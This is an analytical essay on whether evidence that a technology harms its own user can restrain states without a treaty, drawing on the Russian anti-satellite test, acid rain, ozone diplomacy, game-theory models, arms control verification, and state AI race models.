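# Can evidence of self-inflicted harm restrain states' use of dangerous technology without a treaty?

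## When a technology harms the state that uses it

Some technologies damage the state that uses them as well as its rivals. Fallout from a nuclear test can drift back over the country that conducted it, and a disease that an army spreads among its enemies can infect the army too. In a small, well-recorded case, Russia fired a missile at Cosmos 1408, one of its own inactive satellites, on 15 November 2021. The test produced more than 1,500 trackable fragments, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *U.S. Response to Russian Anti-Satellite Test*. The Arms Control Association's *Russian ASAT Test Creates Massive Debris* reports that the missile hit the satellite about 80 kilometres above the orbit of the International Space Station. Two of the seven people on board the station were Russian. The crew shut the hatches to several modules and then, NASA reported, spent about two hours in their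 spacecraft while the station passed through or near the debris.

The next day Russia's Defence Ministry admitted the test but denied any danger to the station, in a statement quoted in DW's *Russia accuses US of hypocrisy in space* (2021). Meduza's *Russian military denies that destroyed satellite debris threatened International Space Station* (2021) reports that Moscow told the newspaper Kommersant the test was meant to limit the possibility of sudden harm to Russia's security in space and on land.

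To conclude that evidence of self-inflicted harm restrained a state without a treaty, we need to show that someone documented the harm, that the government concerned believed the evidence, and that this belief changed its policy. The harm from Cosmos 1408 is well documented, but much of the documentation came from a rival government, which gives officials in Moscow a reason to discount it. The public denial doesn't show what those officials thought in private. Since they may never have believed the evidence, we can't attribute a change of policy to that belief.

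### The terms

An externality, a term from economics, is a cost that an actor imposes on others and does not pay for. Helbling (2010) notes in *What Are Externalities?*, an introduction for the International Monetary Fund, that decisions to consume, produce or invest often affect people outside the transaction. NASA's administrator complained that the Russian debris also threatened the Chinese space station, and that threat is an externality of the test. The danger to the two Russian cosmonauts is own harm, the part of the damage that falls on the state that causes it. A self-defeating externality harms others and also harms the actor that causes it, undermining that actor's own aims. The term does not specify how large the own harm is, and a state can suffer it and still gain overall.

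A technology can harm the state that uses it in different ways. Orbital mechanics brings debris back to the state that created it, whatever anyone decides, but in the First World War the harm to Germany came from how its enemies reacted to a weapon. German troops carried a saw-edged bayonet that reportedly caused grievous wounds. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts that Germany withdrew it unilaterally after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing any soldier they found with one. The saw edge was of little use in battle, so it took little harm to German troops to outweigh its value.

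A government that decides to hold back can do so through a unilateral initiative, a limit it adopts without requiring other states to do the same. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, credit such initiatives with speed and with letting each state fit the limit to its own forces. However, rivals may not reciprocate, there is usually no agreed way to check compliance, and the government can also drop the limit quickly. Current examples include national pledges not to carry out destructive anti-satellite tests and Russia's declared intention to stay within the ceilings of New START, the US–Russian treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, for at least a year after the treaty expired in February 2026.

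An informal norm is a shared expectation of restraint that nobody has written down as an obligation. CNAS describes tacit agreements that produce mutual restraint, and state practice can also give rise to customary international law over time. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary, non-binding step, such as a hotline or a notification, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding between rivals. It may not limit the dangerous technology itself. A treaty legally binds its parties and may also provide for verification, the means by which one state checks whether another is keeping to a limit. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, a study of arms control since the eighteenth century, finds provisions ranging from intrusive inspection to self-reporting.

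### A worked example

In this example, which uses hypothetical numbers, two states can each use a technology. Each use gains the user 10 but harms both the user and its rival by h. If both use it, each ends up with 10 − 2h, because each suffers from its own use and the other's. If only one uses it, that state gets 10 − h and the other gets −h. If neither does, both get 0.

| Harm per use (h) | Both use it | One uses it alone | Neither uses it |
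|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +4 each | user +7, rival −3 | 0 each |
| 7 | −4 each | user +3, rival −7 | 0 each |
| 12 | −14 each | user −2, rival −12 | 0 each |

While h is below 5, both states benefit from using the technology. At h = 3, each still comes out 4 ahead after subtracting the damage. Even if a campaigner fully documented that damage, neither government would have a self-interested reason to stop.

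When h is between 5 and 10, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. Suppose h = 7. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 by going ahead and 0 by holding back. If the rival goes ahead, the state gets −4 by going ahead and −7 by holding back. Going ahead is better by 3 in either case, so both states do it and end up with −4, when they could have had 0. Neither state can change the harm it suffers from its rival's use, so each weighs only its gain of 10 against the harm its own use does to it.

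When h is above 10, a state does worse by using the technology, whatever its rival does. At h = 12, a state that uses it alone loses 2. If its rival uses the technology, the state loses 12 by holding back and 14 by joining in. Each state therefore stops on its own, without needing the other to promise restraint or accept inspections.

The effect of this kind of evidence therefore depends on where it moves the estimate of h. If it raises the believed h from 3 to 7, both governments learn that they are jointly damaging themselves, but each still gains by carrying on. If it raises the believed h from 3 to 12, both stop without an agreement. A study can establish beyond doubt that the conduct is bad for everyone without showing that it would leave a state worse off even if it alone did it.

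Whether a state uses the technology depends on its own share of the damage. Suppose each use does 14 units of damage in all. If 7 fall on the user, it goes ahead, as above. If 12 fall on the user and 2 on the rival, the user stops. If 2 fall on the user and 12 on the rival, the user goes ahead with a net gain of 8. The total is 14 in every case, so research meant to move a particular government has to show where the damage falls. Research could also lower a government's estimate of the benefit. At h = 7, a government that came to think the technology was worth 6 to it, rather than 10, would stop.

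Evidence that moves states' estimate of h within the middle range can still help a negotiation, though it can't replace one. If the estimate rises from 7 to 9, each state still uses the technology. But the loss from joint use grows from 4 to 8, which makes an agreement more valuable, and the advantage of cheating on one shrinks from 3 to 1.

In this example, each state's choice depends on how much harm it believes the technology causes, and two governments may disagree about that. If one estimates h at 12 and the other at 7, the first stops and the second continues, whatever the true figure is. The example also assumes that each state cares only about its own gains and losses. A government willing to lose 2 so long as its rival lost 12 would go ahead even at the top of the scale.

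### When the danger is shared

In the worked example, each use adds its own damage, roughly as with debris and fallout. Other dangers are more like a single accident that ruins everyone, whoever causes it. In that case, the first use by any state might do a harm of 12 to every state, with a second user adding nothing. If its rival holds back, a state should too, because using the technology alone would bring 10 − 12 = −2 instead of 0. If its rival goes ahead, the state suffers the harm anyway and does better by joining in, which brings −2, than by abstaining, which brings −12. A harm of 12 is therefore no longer enough by itself to stop each state, which will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same.

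Political scientists call this a trust dilemma, and it is central to much recent writing on advanced AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would be "self-defeating" for the states involved. But it also argues that states will race if they believe others will, even though they prefer mutual restraint. It proposes a verification regime as the remedy.

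*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology until each chooses to stop for good. The chance of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits depends only on how far the leader has gone. (The paper is about companies but notes that the model may also apply to states.) When the risk is high relative to the profit from a further step, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each firm sees at once that the other has stopped, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and, as the only one still adding to the danger, will prefer to stop too. If firms learn this too slowly, there are possible outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The size of the harm is common knowledge throughout, so better evidence of harm would not prevent these outcomes.

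The closest published relative of the worked example is Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. It is a preprint without peer review, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it is safe. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and C stands for the cost of that catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. The paper derives the values of C at which a state changes its mind. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the paper plots, the formulas work out as follows:

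- below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does;
- between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if the other pauses and races if the other races;
- above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

The middle band is wide because a state that pauses alone gains little safety. Its chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, while the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%, since the rival is still racing and will probably win. A smaller prize for winning helps. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, the upper threshold drops from 8.9 to about 5.9.

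Roussel and colleagues say that governments act on the potential loss they perceive, and argue that this perceived loss is rising. Their evidence consists of open letters, opinion polls, an international declaration and the founding of AI safety institutes. This evidence seems thin, because it shows that concern has spread but not how large a loss governments expect. A government can found an institute without believing that the potential loss is nine times the prize, or even twice.

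Whether a state can stop alone can also depend on how long it stops. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates two countries competing in AI, where a pause means halting work on capabilities while safety research continues. When both race at full speed, the probability of global catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by both cuts it to 27%, and a pause by one country alone cuts it to 29%. But a lone pause longer than 12 months would let the follower overtake, while a mutual pause can last longer. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and on both countries complying. Still, they suggest a possibility that the simple example leaves out. Harm to itself may justify a state in stopping alone for a while, but it may be able to extend the pause only if its rival pauses too.

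### Why treaties so seldom fill the gap

A treaty adds little where each state would stop anyway. Vaynman observes that states which expect their interests to align can coordinate restraint informally, without having to monitor each other. Treaties matter when states want joint restraint but won't restrain themselves alone, and such treaties are scarce. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states.

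Part of the difficulty is that cheating is hard to detect. At h = 7, a state that secretly breaks an agreement gains 3 and leaves its rival with a loss of 7, so neither will sign without some form of inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspection must reveal enough to catch a violation, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. The paper argues that this happened in Iraq after the Gulf War, where Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections, although it had nothing to hide, because it expected the United States to use what the inspectors learned in its efforts to overthrow him. A further complication is that almost all technology has civilian uses, which, as *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023)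 points out, states do not want to give up for the sake of a military limit.

If treaties are this hard to get, it matters what evidence can do without them. There are three broad views. The first is that evidence of self-inflicted harm can be enough, because a government convinced that its conduct does it more harm than good will stop for its own sake. The second, more sceptical view is that without binding commitments, states give up only what they can spare. This fits CNAS's finding that a weapon's military value matters most in whether states want to control it. The third is that more information can intensify competition. Fudenberg and Koh call transparency "double-edged", and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on the risk of disaster.

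## The view that evidence of self-inflicted harm can be enough

A government may not know what is in its own interest. It can easily tell that it wants cheap oil or a secure border, but it needs help to find out whether the gas in its citizens' spray cans will give them skin cancer. People who think evidence can restrain states base their argument on this kind of ignorance, which experts may be able to correct.

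The political scientist Peter Haas gave this idea its best-known form. In his *Introduction* to a collection of studies on knowledge and power, Haas (1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. When an issue is too technical for officials to judge alone, they turn to these experts. Haas stresses that officials in such cases need an account of a physical or social process and its likely consequences, rather than a guess about what other governments intend. The experts may tell a government outright where its interest lies, or point out the features of the problem that let officials work out that interest for themselves. If the experts also gain power inside ministries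 and international secretariats, their influence can last.

Haas had already applied the idea to the Mediterranean, whose coastal states adopted a joint plan against pollution in 1975. In *Do regimes matter?* (1989), he argues that the plan empowered a group of experts, who then redirected their governments towards new objectives. Algeria is the most telling case because it was a one-party state whose government had at first dismissed pollution control as a rich country's concern that would hold back Algerian industry. Haas says Algeria came to support pollution control after its own marine scientists gained influence in the administration. These scientists could point to harm Algeria was doing to itself, since much of the sewage and industrial waste a country discharges into the sea pollutes its own beaches and fisheries.

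However, the Mediterranean agreement came before the scientists persuaded their governments. The plan paid for monitoring and equipped laboratories, which gave the scientists their standing at home. It required little of governments at first, so it didn't force them to change course, but without it the evidence might not have reached them.

In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), Joseph Nye applied a similar argument to the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. He accepted that no overall set of rules governed the relationship, so he looked at five parts of it: the destructive power of the weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of the deterrent forces. Nye defined learning as a change in leaders' beliefs caused by new information. He found different degrees of it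 in each area, and argued that learning both shapes and depends on the rules that states develop. A government that learns in a simple way finds better means to the same ends, while deeper learning leads it to reconsider the ends.

The control of nuclear weapons is the clearest example of how this could work without a treaty. A nuclear weapon that goes off by accident, or in the hands of a rogue officer, endangers its owner before anyone else. The United States began fitting coded locks to some of its weapons in the early 1960s, although no agreement required it. But the locks made the arsenal safer to own, not smaller, so this was the simple kind of learning. A state can take harm to itself seriously and respond by managing the technology better, without giving any of it up.

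### Six links

Haas and Nye wrote about very different problems, but in both, evidence has to go through the same steps before it changes what a state does.

| What has to happen | What can prevent it |
|---|---|
| Someone measures the harm | The damage builds up slowly or out of sight, or the government keeps the measurements secret |
| Scientists trace the harm to its source | There are many sources, or the industry responsible disputes the cause |
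| They show that it falls on the state itself | Wind, water or distance carries most of the damage to other countries |
| Officials believe them | The evidence comes from a rival, or from forecasts that keep changing |
| The finding reaches those who decide | The experts have no access, or the ministry that hears them protects the industry |
| Those who decide weigh the harm against the gain | The gain is larger, or the people who would lose it have more power than the people who suffer |

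If each of the six links in this chain had an independent 80% chance of holding, all six would hold only about a quarter of the time. But the links aren't independent, because a government that employs good scientists will measure more harm and is also more likely to believe the results and pass them upwards.

Most of the chain determines what a government believes about h, which in the worked example is the harm it suffers from its own use of the technology. The government considers the gain only in the final step, when it weighs the harm against it. China's leaders, for example, had to weigh smog in their own cities against industrial growth, and proof that the smog was harmful did not by itself settle how much growth to give up.

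Haas accepts that the final judgment is largely political. He concludes that the influence of expert networks still depends strongly on how power is distributed between states. John Ikenberry, a contributor to his collection, studied the economists who helped design the postwar economic settlement and found that experts could agree only in areas removed from day-to-day politics.

### Acid rain

In the late 1960s Scandinavian scientists claimed that pollution from far away was acidifying their lakes. Most people then regarded air pollution as a local nuisance that tall chimneys could cure, but tall chimneys made the problem worse for everyone downwind. Burning coal and oil releases oxides of sulphur and nitrogen. Wetstone and Rosencranz explain in *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe* that these may come down as acid hundreds or even thousands of miles away. The history *Combatting “Acid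 Rain”* recounts that the main polluting countries opposed spending money to protect such distant places.

Sweden cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by more than 40% in the decade to the early 1980s, but it could not clean up sulphur that arrived from abroad. Britain and West Germany, two of the largest emitters, saw little reason to help because, as far as their governments knew, their emissions harmed only other countries.

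Joint research changed this in stages. From the 1970s, a network of monitoring stations across Europe, in both Cold War blocs, sampled air and rain by common methods. Modellers combined the samples with emissions and wind data to estimate how much of each country's sulphur fell on every other country. They set out the results in a grid, with emitting countries along one side and receiving countries along the other. Norway could use the grid to show where its acid came from. The diagonal showed each government how much of its country's sulphur fell on its own territory, which for a large country was often a great deal.

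In 1979 European and North American governments signed a convention promising to limit air pollution as far as possible, but they committed to no specific figures. In the early 1980s German foresters and soil scientists reported widespread damage to trees, which the press called *Waldsterben*, or forest death. At a conference in Stockholm in 1982 the West German government reversed its position and supported deep cuts, and the next year it ordered large power stations to remove most of the sulphur from their smoke. Switzerland, Austria and the Netherlands also moved towards supporting cuts as surveys found damage at home. In March 1984 ten countries pledged to cut sulphur emissions by 30%, and in 1985 a protocol to the convention made the pledge legally binding.

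Most of the governments that signed the protocol had already decided to make the cuts, so Levy (1993) concluded in *European acid rain* that signing reflected their policy more than it caused it. He thought the convention influenced governments mainly through information. Its research programmes led them to look for damage on their own territory, which they might not have done otherwise. Regular reporting also let everyone see which governments were cutting emissions. Levy called this "tote-board diplomacy", after the boards that display running totals in public.

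From the late 1980s scientists took the same approach further by mapping damage. They worked out a critical load for each area, the amount of acid its soil and water could absorb without lasting harm, and compared maps of critical loads with maps of acid deposits to show where a country was exceeding its limit. Each participating country drew up its own map by a shared method, so ministers heard about the losses from national scientists rather than from an aggrieved neighbour. Negotiators combined the maps with RAINS, a computer model from IIASA, a research institute near Vienna that both Cold War blocs had founded, to compare what different cuts would cost with how much damage each would prevent. A second sulphur protocol, signed in 1994, set a different target for each country on this basis.

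This is good evidence for the view, but three details complicate it. West Germany changed sides years before the maps of critical loads existed, and alarm over its forests influenced it more than the monitoring grid did. The Green party was also winning votes, which gave other parties a reason to act whatever they thought of the science. The forests did not die on the scale that the German press had predicted, so West Germany acted on a belief about its own harm that was partly wrong. The case therefore supports the claim that beliefs about self-inflicted harm can change policy, but it gives less support to the claim that governments respond to the quality of the evidence.

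Britain responded much more slowly. Prevailing winds carried much of its sulphur out over the North Sea, and its government refused to sign the 1985 protocol. The government began to shift later in the decade, after research on acidified lakes in Scotland and Wales. In 1988 it accepted cuts at its large power stations, but as part of binding European Community law and under years of pressure from its neighbours. In Britain, where the harm at home was small, information and embarrassment alone did not produce the same result.

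A separate problem is working out how much of the fall in Europe's emissions was due to the convention, since countries were also switching fuels for other reasons. Helm and Sprinz developed a measure of how much a regime itself helps solve a problem and tested it on European acid rain.

### Ozone

The ozone case offers something that acid rain lacks, which is a government's own estimate of what it stood to gain by acting alone.

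In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer filters out ultraviolet light, and researchers had linked its loss to skin cancer in 1971. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) describes what followed. An executive of DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, told a Senate panel that the theory was speculative. American consumers nonetheless cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency banned CFCs as propellants in nonessential aerosols, and aerosol production fell by nearly 95%. Sweden, Norway and Canada also restricted CFC aerosols. These changes came years before the first international agreement on ozone in 1985.

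Sunstein stresses how easy the decision was, since the benefits of cutting CFC use clearly outweighed the burden. People could picture skin cancer, and giving up spray cans was a small sacrifice. The United States also accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use, so a large share of the danger to Americans came from their own country.

But in 1982, after a change of administration, members of the American delegation to the international talks indicated that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. The ban stayed in place anyway. Manufacturers had already switched to other propellants and had little to gain from switching back, which suggests that a limit can outlast the belief that produced it when lifting it brings no benefit.

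The European Community had the same science but refused to follow the United States. Britain exported CFCs, and Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest producers, had influence with the British government. European officials accused the Americans of scaremongering, and later suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes and wanted regulation to help sell them. In 1985 scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. Two years later, the British government was still arguing for caution in the negotiations. The British were no less vulnerable to ultraviolet light than Americans, but officials responded differently because of whom they trusted and what the industry was worth to them.

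In 1987 the EPA wanted deep cuts in CFCs, but the White House budget office did not. On 15 May the Council of Economic Advisers, which gives the president economic advice, sent a White House official a one-page memo, *Ozone Background Paper*, on the controls then under negotiation. In it, Moore (1987) calculated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 993,000 deaths from skin cancer among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. It would cost no more than $13 billion, and the benefits would be about 100 times the costs. A further cut of 30% would save another 78,700 lives, but with a much lower ratio of benefits to costs. Sunstein quotes a senior participant who called the council's analysis a "major break" in the dispute. The memo is a rare written record of evidence of self-inflicted harm being sent to decision-makers, in this case four months before they acted.

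Moore's figures covered controls that many countries would adopt together. The estimate for the United States acting alone comes from the EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988). Sunstein takes these numbers from the economist Scott Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*, and they match the EPA's. The benefits and costs are in billions of 1985 dollars and include only those to the United States. The projections of ozone loss come from Sunstein.

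| | No controls | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

If these figures are even roughly right, the United States had strong reason to stop regardless of what other states did, because acting alone would have returned about $65 for every dollar spent. Sunstein concludes that the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma for the countries that mattered most.

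The numbers depend heavily on their assumptions. Nearly all the benefit comes from preventing skin cancer deaths, which the EPA valued at $3 million each, and it discounted future benefits at only 2% a year. At 6%, the benefits from avoided deaths were still about 12 times the costs, but that test was for joint action under the treaty. Acting alone would also only have delayed the ozone loss, which by 2100 would have been almost as large as with no controls because other countries' emissions would have kept growing.

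The EPA published this analysis in August 1988, almost a year after the United States signed the Montreal Protocol, and included the American-only case "for comparison purposes only". The table shows that the United States had a strong selfish reason to act alone, but not that officials had this figure in mind when they negotiated. The memo that did reach them in time was about countries acting together.

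Sunstein contrasts this record with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on greenhouse gases, which the United States refused to ratify. Prominent analyses at the time suggested that complying alone would cost the country a great deal and gain it little, and some found that it would lose overall even if every member country complied. American officials of both parties believed those estimates, Sunstein argues, though he doesn't endorse them himself. Both agreements dealt with global damage from industrial gases, but the United States led one and rejected the other because it expected a different balance of gains and losses for itself.

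### If evidence was enough, why were there treaties?

Both of these successes ended in binding agreements, so they are weak support for the claim that evidence can work without one. The ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol, also relied on more than information. It restricts trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and since 1990 a fund has helped poorer countries pay to comply. Barrett emphasizes enforcement and the danger that production will move to countries without controls.

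The usual reply is that the first countries to act did so for their own sake. The American aerosol ban came nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and West Germany ordered its power stations to clean up two years before the sulphur protocol. Sunstein cites work by the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who found that many countries cut CFCs before the Montreal Protocol took effect, and by more than it required. A treaty can't have forced a government to do what it had already done. On this account, evidence was enough for the countries that acted early, and the treaties brought in the rest.

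That reply is right about the aerosol ban but weaker for the later cuts in CFCs, because governments could see a treaty coming. Sunstein concedes that some of these cuts might not have happened without the prospect of an obligation or the information spread by the negotiations.

The reply also overstates how much the United States did alone. The 1978 ban covered aerosols, the use of CFCs that was cheapest to replace, and left refrigeration, foam and solvents largely untouched. Sunstein writes that the United States had essentially complied with the protocol before it existed, but this is hard to reconcile with the EPA's estimate that compliance would cost $21 billion. The EPA also noted that CFC production grew faster than it had expected in 1986 and 1987. If restricting the remaining uses was worth 65 times its cost, the United States had a strong reason to do so alone, yet for nine years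 it didn't. Ignorance explains some of the delay, since the best estimates came late. But American producers also feared that foreign competitors would take over the market, as European producers had come to dominate CFC emissions after the aerosol ban. For this reason, DuPont warned that an agreement had to be as broad as possible.

Evidence alone did not persuade other countries to cut CFCs. The European Community wanted a freeze and accepted a 50% cut only after months of bargaining. India, China and other developing countries saw no reason of their own to make cuts, and they pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90% of its CFCs. Sunstein suggests that the threat of skin cancer may have mattered less to some of them because it falls mainly on light-skinned people. If so, their own share of the harm was too small to persuade them, and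 richer countries had to supply the rest of the incentive.

Evidence of self-inflicted harm did restrain states without a treaty, but only governments that bore much of the damage from their own conduct, and only in uses they could give up cheaply. Once restraint became expensive, or let a foreign competitor gain, even the best-informed government waited for others. These cases were also favourable because no government wanted its neighbours to have more skin cancer or fewer fish, so none had a reason to accept harm at home in order to do greater harm abroad. A government deciding whether to keep a weapon may well have that reason. The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, three years before states concluded a treaty banning them, is therefore a harder test than spray cans.

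## The view that states need binding commitments, or give up only what they can spare

Realists, who see international politics mainly as a struggle for power and security, suspect that governments usually give up weapons of little use and cite the harm afterwards as the reason. Institutionalists, who study how agreements alter what states do, accept that a government may sincerely believe the evidence of harm, but argue that it will go ahead anyway if it still gains by doing so. Both groups conclude that evidence of self-inflicted harm rarely restrains a state from doing something it values.

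### Weapons that states can spare

The United States and Russia made deep cuts in their nuclear arsenals after the Cold War. In *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*, a speech to the US Air Force, Ford (2021), a former senior American arms control official, describes the eliminated weapons as ones the two countries no longer needed once tensions had eased. The two countries signed a treaty in Moscow in 2002, but in Ford's view it "merely codified" cuts that each had already decided to make for its own reasons. He expected further cuts to be much harder now that tensions were rising again.

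The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, ridicules the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* is less pessimistic, arguing from a wider range of cases that arms control is possible in tense times as well as calm ones. But an agreement reached in tense times may still cover only what both sides could spare.

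Historical comparisons give the realists some support. CNAS reviews work by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof on why states accept limits on some weapons and resist them on others. Watts lists six factors and Crootof eight, including public opposition and the kind of injury a weapon causes, but both treat the weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important. For example, states have banned weapons that leave fragments in the body which X-rays can't detect. Glass fragments make a wound harder to treat, but they aren't needed to put a soldier out of action, so an army loses almost nothing by giving them up. CNAS finds that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective, but it calls the conclusion that states can never ban a useful weapon "oversimplified".

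Governments can also propose limits to gain an advantage. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, counts advantage as one of three purposes of arms control, alongside disarmament and stability. Coe and Vaynman cite Maurer's finding that the United States favoured limits on the kinds of arms in which the Soviet Union was ahead. A government in that position has good reason to talk about the dangers of those arms, so its sincerity is hard to judge from what it says.

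The realist argument can become circular. If giving up a weapon counts as proof that the weapon was useless, no case could count against the argument. Realists need a measure of the weapon's usefulness that predates the decision to give it up.

### When every government believes the evidence

Scott Barrett's argument holds even if every government is sincere. Suppose every government in the worked example knows that the harm h is 7, so each still gains by going ahead. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), Barrett asks when a treaty can change this, given that countries are free to stay out of it.

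The members of a treaty can threaten to resume using the technology if one of them leaves. The threat is credible only if the remaining members would want to carry it out, since otherwise they would overlook the breach or renegotiate. The worked example is a simple case of Barrett's model, and with two states the threat is credible. If one state leaves, the other gets −7 by holding back alone and −4 by using the technology too, so it uses it. The state that left then also gets −4, instead of the 0 it would have got by staying.

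Now suppose there are three states, and each use harms all of them by 7. If one leaves the treaty, the other two can hold back and get −7 each, or resume use and get 10 − 21 = −11 each, so they will hold back. The state that left keeps its gain of 10 − 7 = 3. Every member can foresee this, so the treaty collapses.

This threat can sustain larger treaties only if little is at stake. To keep 200 states in a treaty, h would have to be about 0.05. Under universal restraint, each state would then give up a benefit of 10 and end up better off by no more than about 0.05. Barrett concludes that a treaty can sustain cooperation among all the world's countries only when the total gains are small. His model treats all countries as identical, and he doesn't use it to work out how far partial cooperation could go.

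On this account, a treaty that requires more needs some other way to penalize states that stay out. The Montreal Protocol did this with trade restrictions, and Barrett points out that the Kyoto Protocol had nothing equivalent. He directly challenges Haas by saying that full cooperation takes more than "an active epistemic community". But Barrett (2008) also warns, in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

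Governments generally keep the treaties they sign, and some legal scholars take this as a sign that enforcement matters little. Barrett quotes a reply by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who argue that compliance is high because states avoid the demanding agreements that would need enforcing. Their reply brings the institutionalist argument closer to the realist one, since it implies that many treaties also require states to give up only what they can spare. According to *Prisoners to me, me, me* (2003), a Times Higher Education review of Barrett's later book, he regards an agreement as a failure if it achieves little more than would have happened anyway. If Ford is right about the Moscow treaty, it failed by that standard even though it was legally binding.

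Evidence can sometimes change the incentives without a penalty. If countries know exactly which limit they must stay within to avoid a disaster, each has a selfish reason to do its part when the group would exceed the limit without it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment in which Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this. Groups of ten players bought chips to prevent a disaster that would cost each player €15. When the players knew that the group needed 150 chips, 80% of groups avoided the disaster. When they knew only that the number lay between 145 and 155, 40% did, and with a range of 140 to 160, none did.

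The payoffs help to explain why precision mattered so much. The more expensive chips cost €1 each and returned 5 cents to the buyer. If the number of chips needed to avoid disaster could be anywhere in a range of 20, buying one more cuts the chance of disaster by about 5 percentage points. That is worth about 75 cents to the buyer, which is less than the chip costs. In a range of 10, the extra chip is worth about €1.50, so it is worth buying.

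Hurlstone and colleagues ran a longer game in which players began with great uncertainty about the limit and some groups received a warning halfway through. A warning that placed the limit within 10% of its expected value increased cooperation, though it did not reliably prevent disaster. A warning that placed it only within 30% did not increase cooperation. The players were university volunteers playing for small sums, with no reason to want one another to lose. Scientists can also seldom be so exact about real dangers. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the safe limit for atmospheric carbon dioxide between 350 and 550 parts per million.

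### What a rival can see

Two states that both want an agreement may still fail to reach one because neither can safely check whether the other is complying. Coe and Vaynman distinguish a "closed deal", in which each side relies on its own spies and satellites, from an open one, in which the states also admit inspectors or share information. A closed deal works only if a state that cheats is likely enough to lose the deal's benefits.

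To illustrate their condition, suppose that keeping to the deal is worth 10 to a state, secretly acquiring a banned weapon is worth 50, and an attempt costs almost nothing and has a 10% chance of success in each period. Cheating then has an expected gain of 5. The state loses the 10 if the attempt succeeds, because the weapon becomes known, or if the attempt fails and the rival detects it. For the expected loss to match the expected gain, the rival needs a 44% chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the chance of success rises to 15%, the rival needs a 71% chance. Rivals must therefore watch much more closely for weapons that a state can build quickly.

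In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers agreed to limit battleships without any inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so foreign spies could see them under construction. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could tell whether a country was complying. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would discover how little war material it had, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing this "bareness of the cupboard".

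The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they negotiated over missiles small and mobile enough to escape detection by satellites. The Americans demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987, after the Americans devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

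Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off between transparency and security in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The trade-off may have caused only part of that arming, since some of the rivals might not have reached an agreement even with a perfect inspection system.

A unilateral pledge or an informal norm usually has no agreed monitoring, so its nearest counterpart in this theory is a closed deal. If states are tempted to go ahead with a technology, informal restraint should last only where rivals can detect a breach for themselves. Rivals can easily detect a missile test that scatters debris in orbit. Software work is harder to detect, which is why Coe and Vaynman expect closed deals to be harder to make on cyber weapons than on warships.

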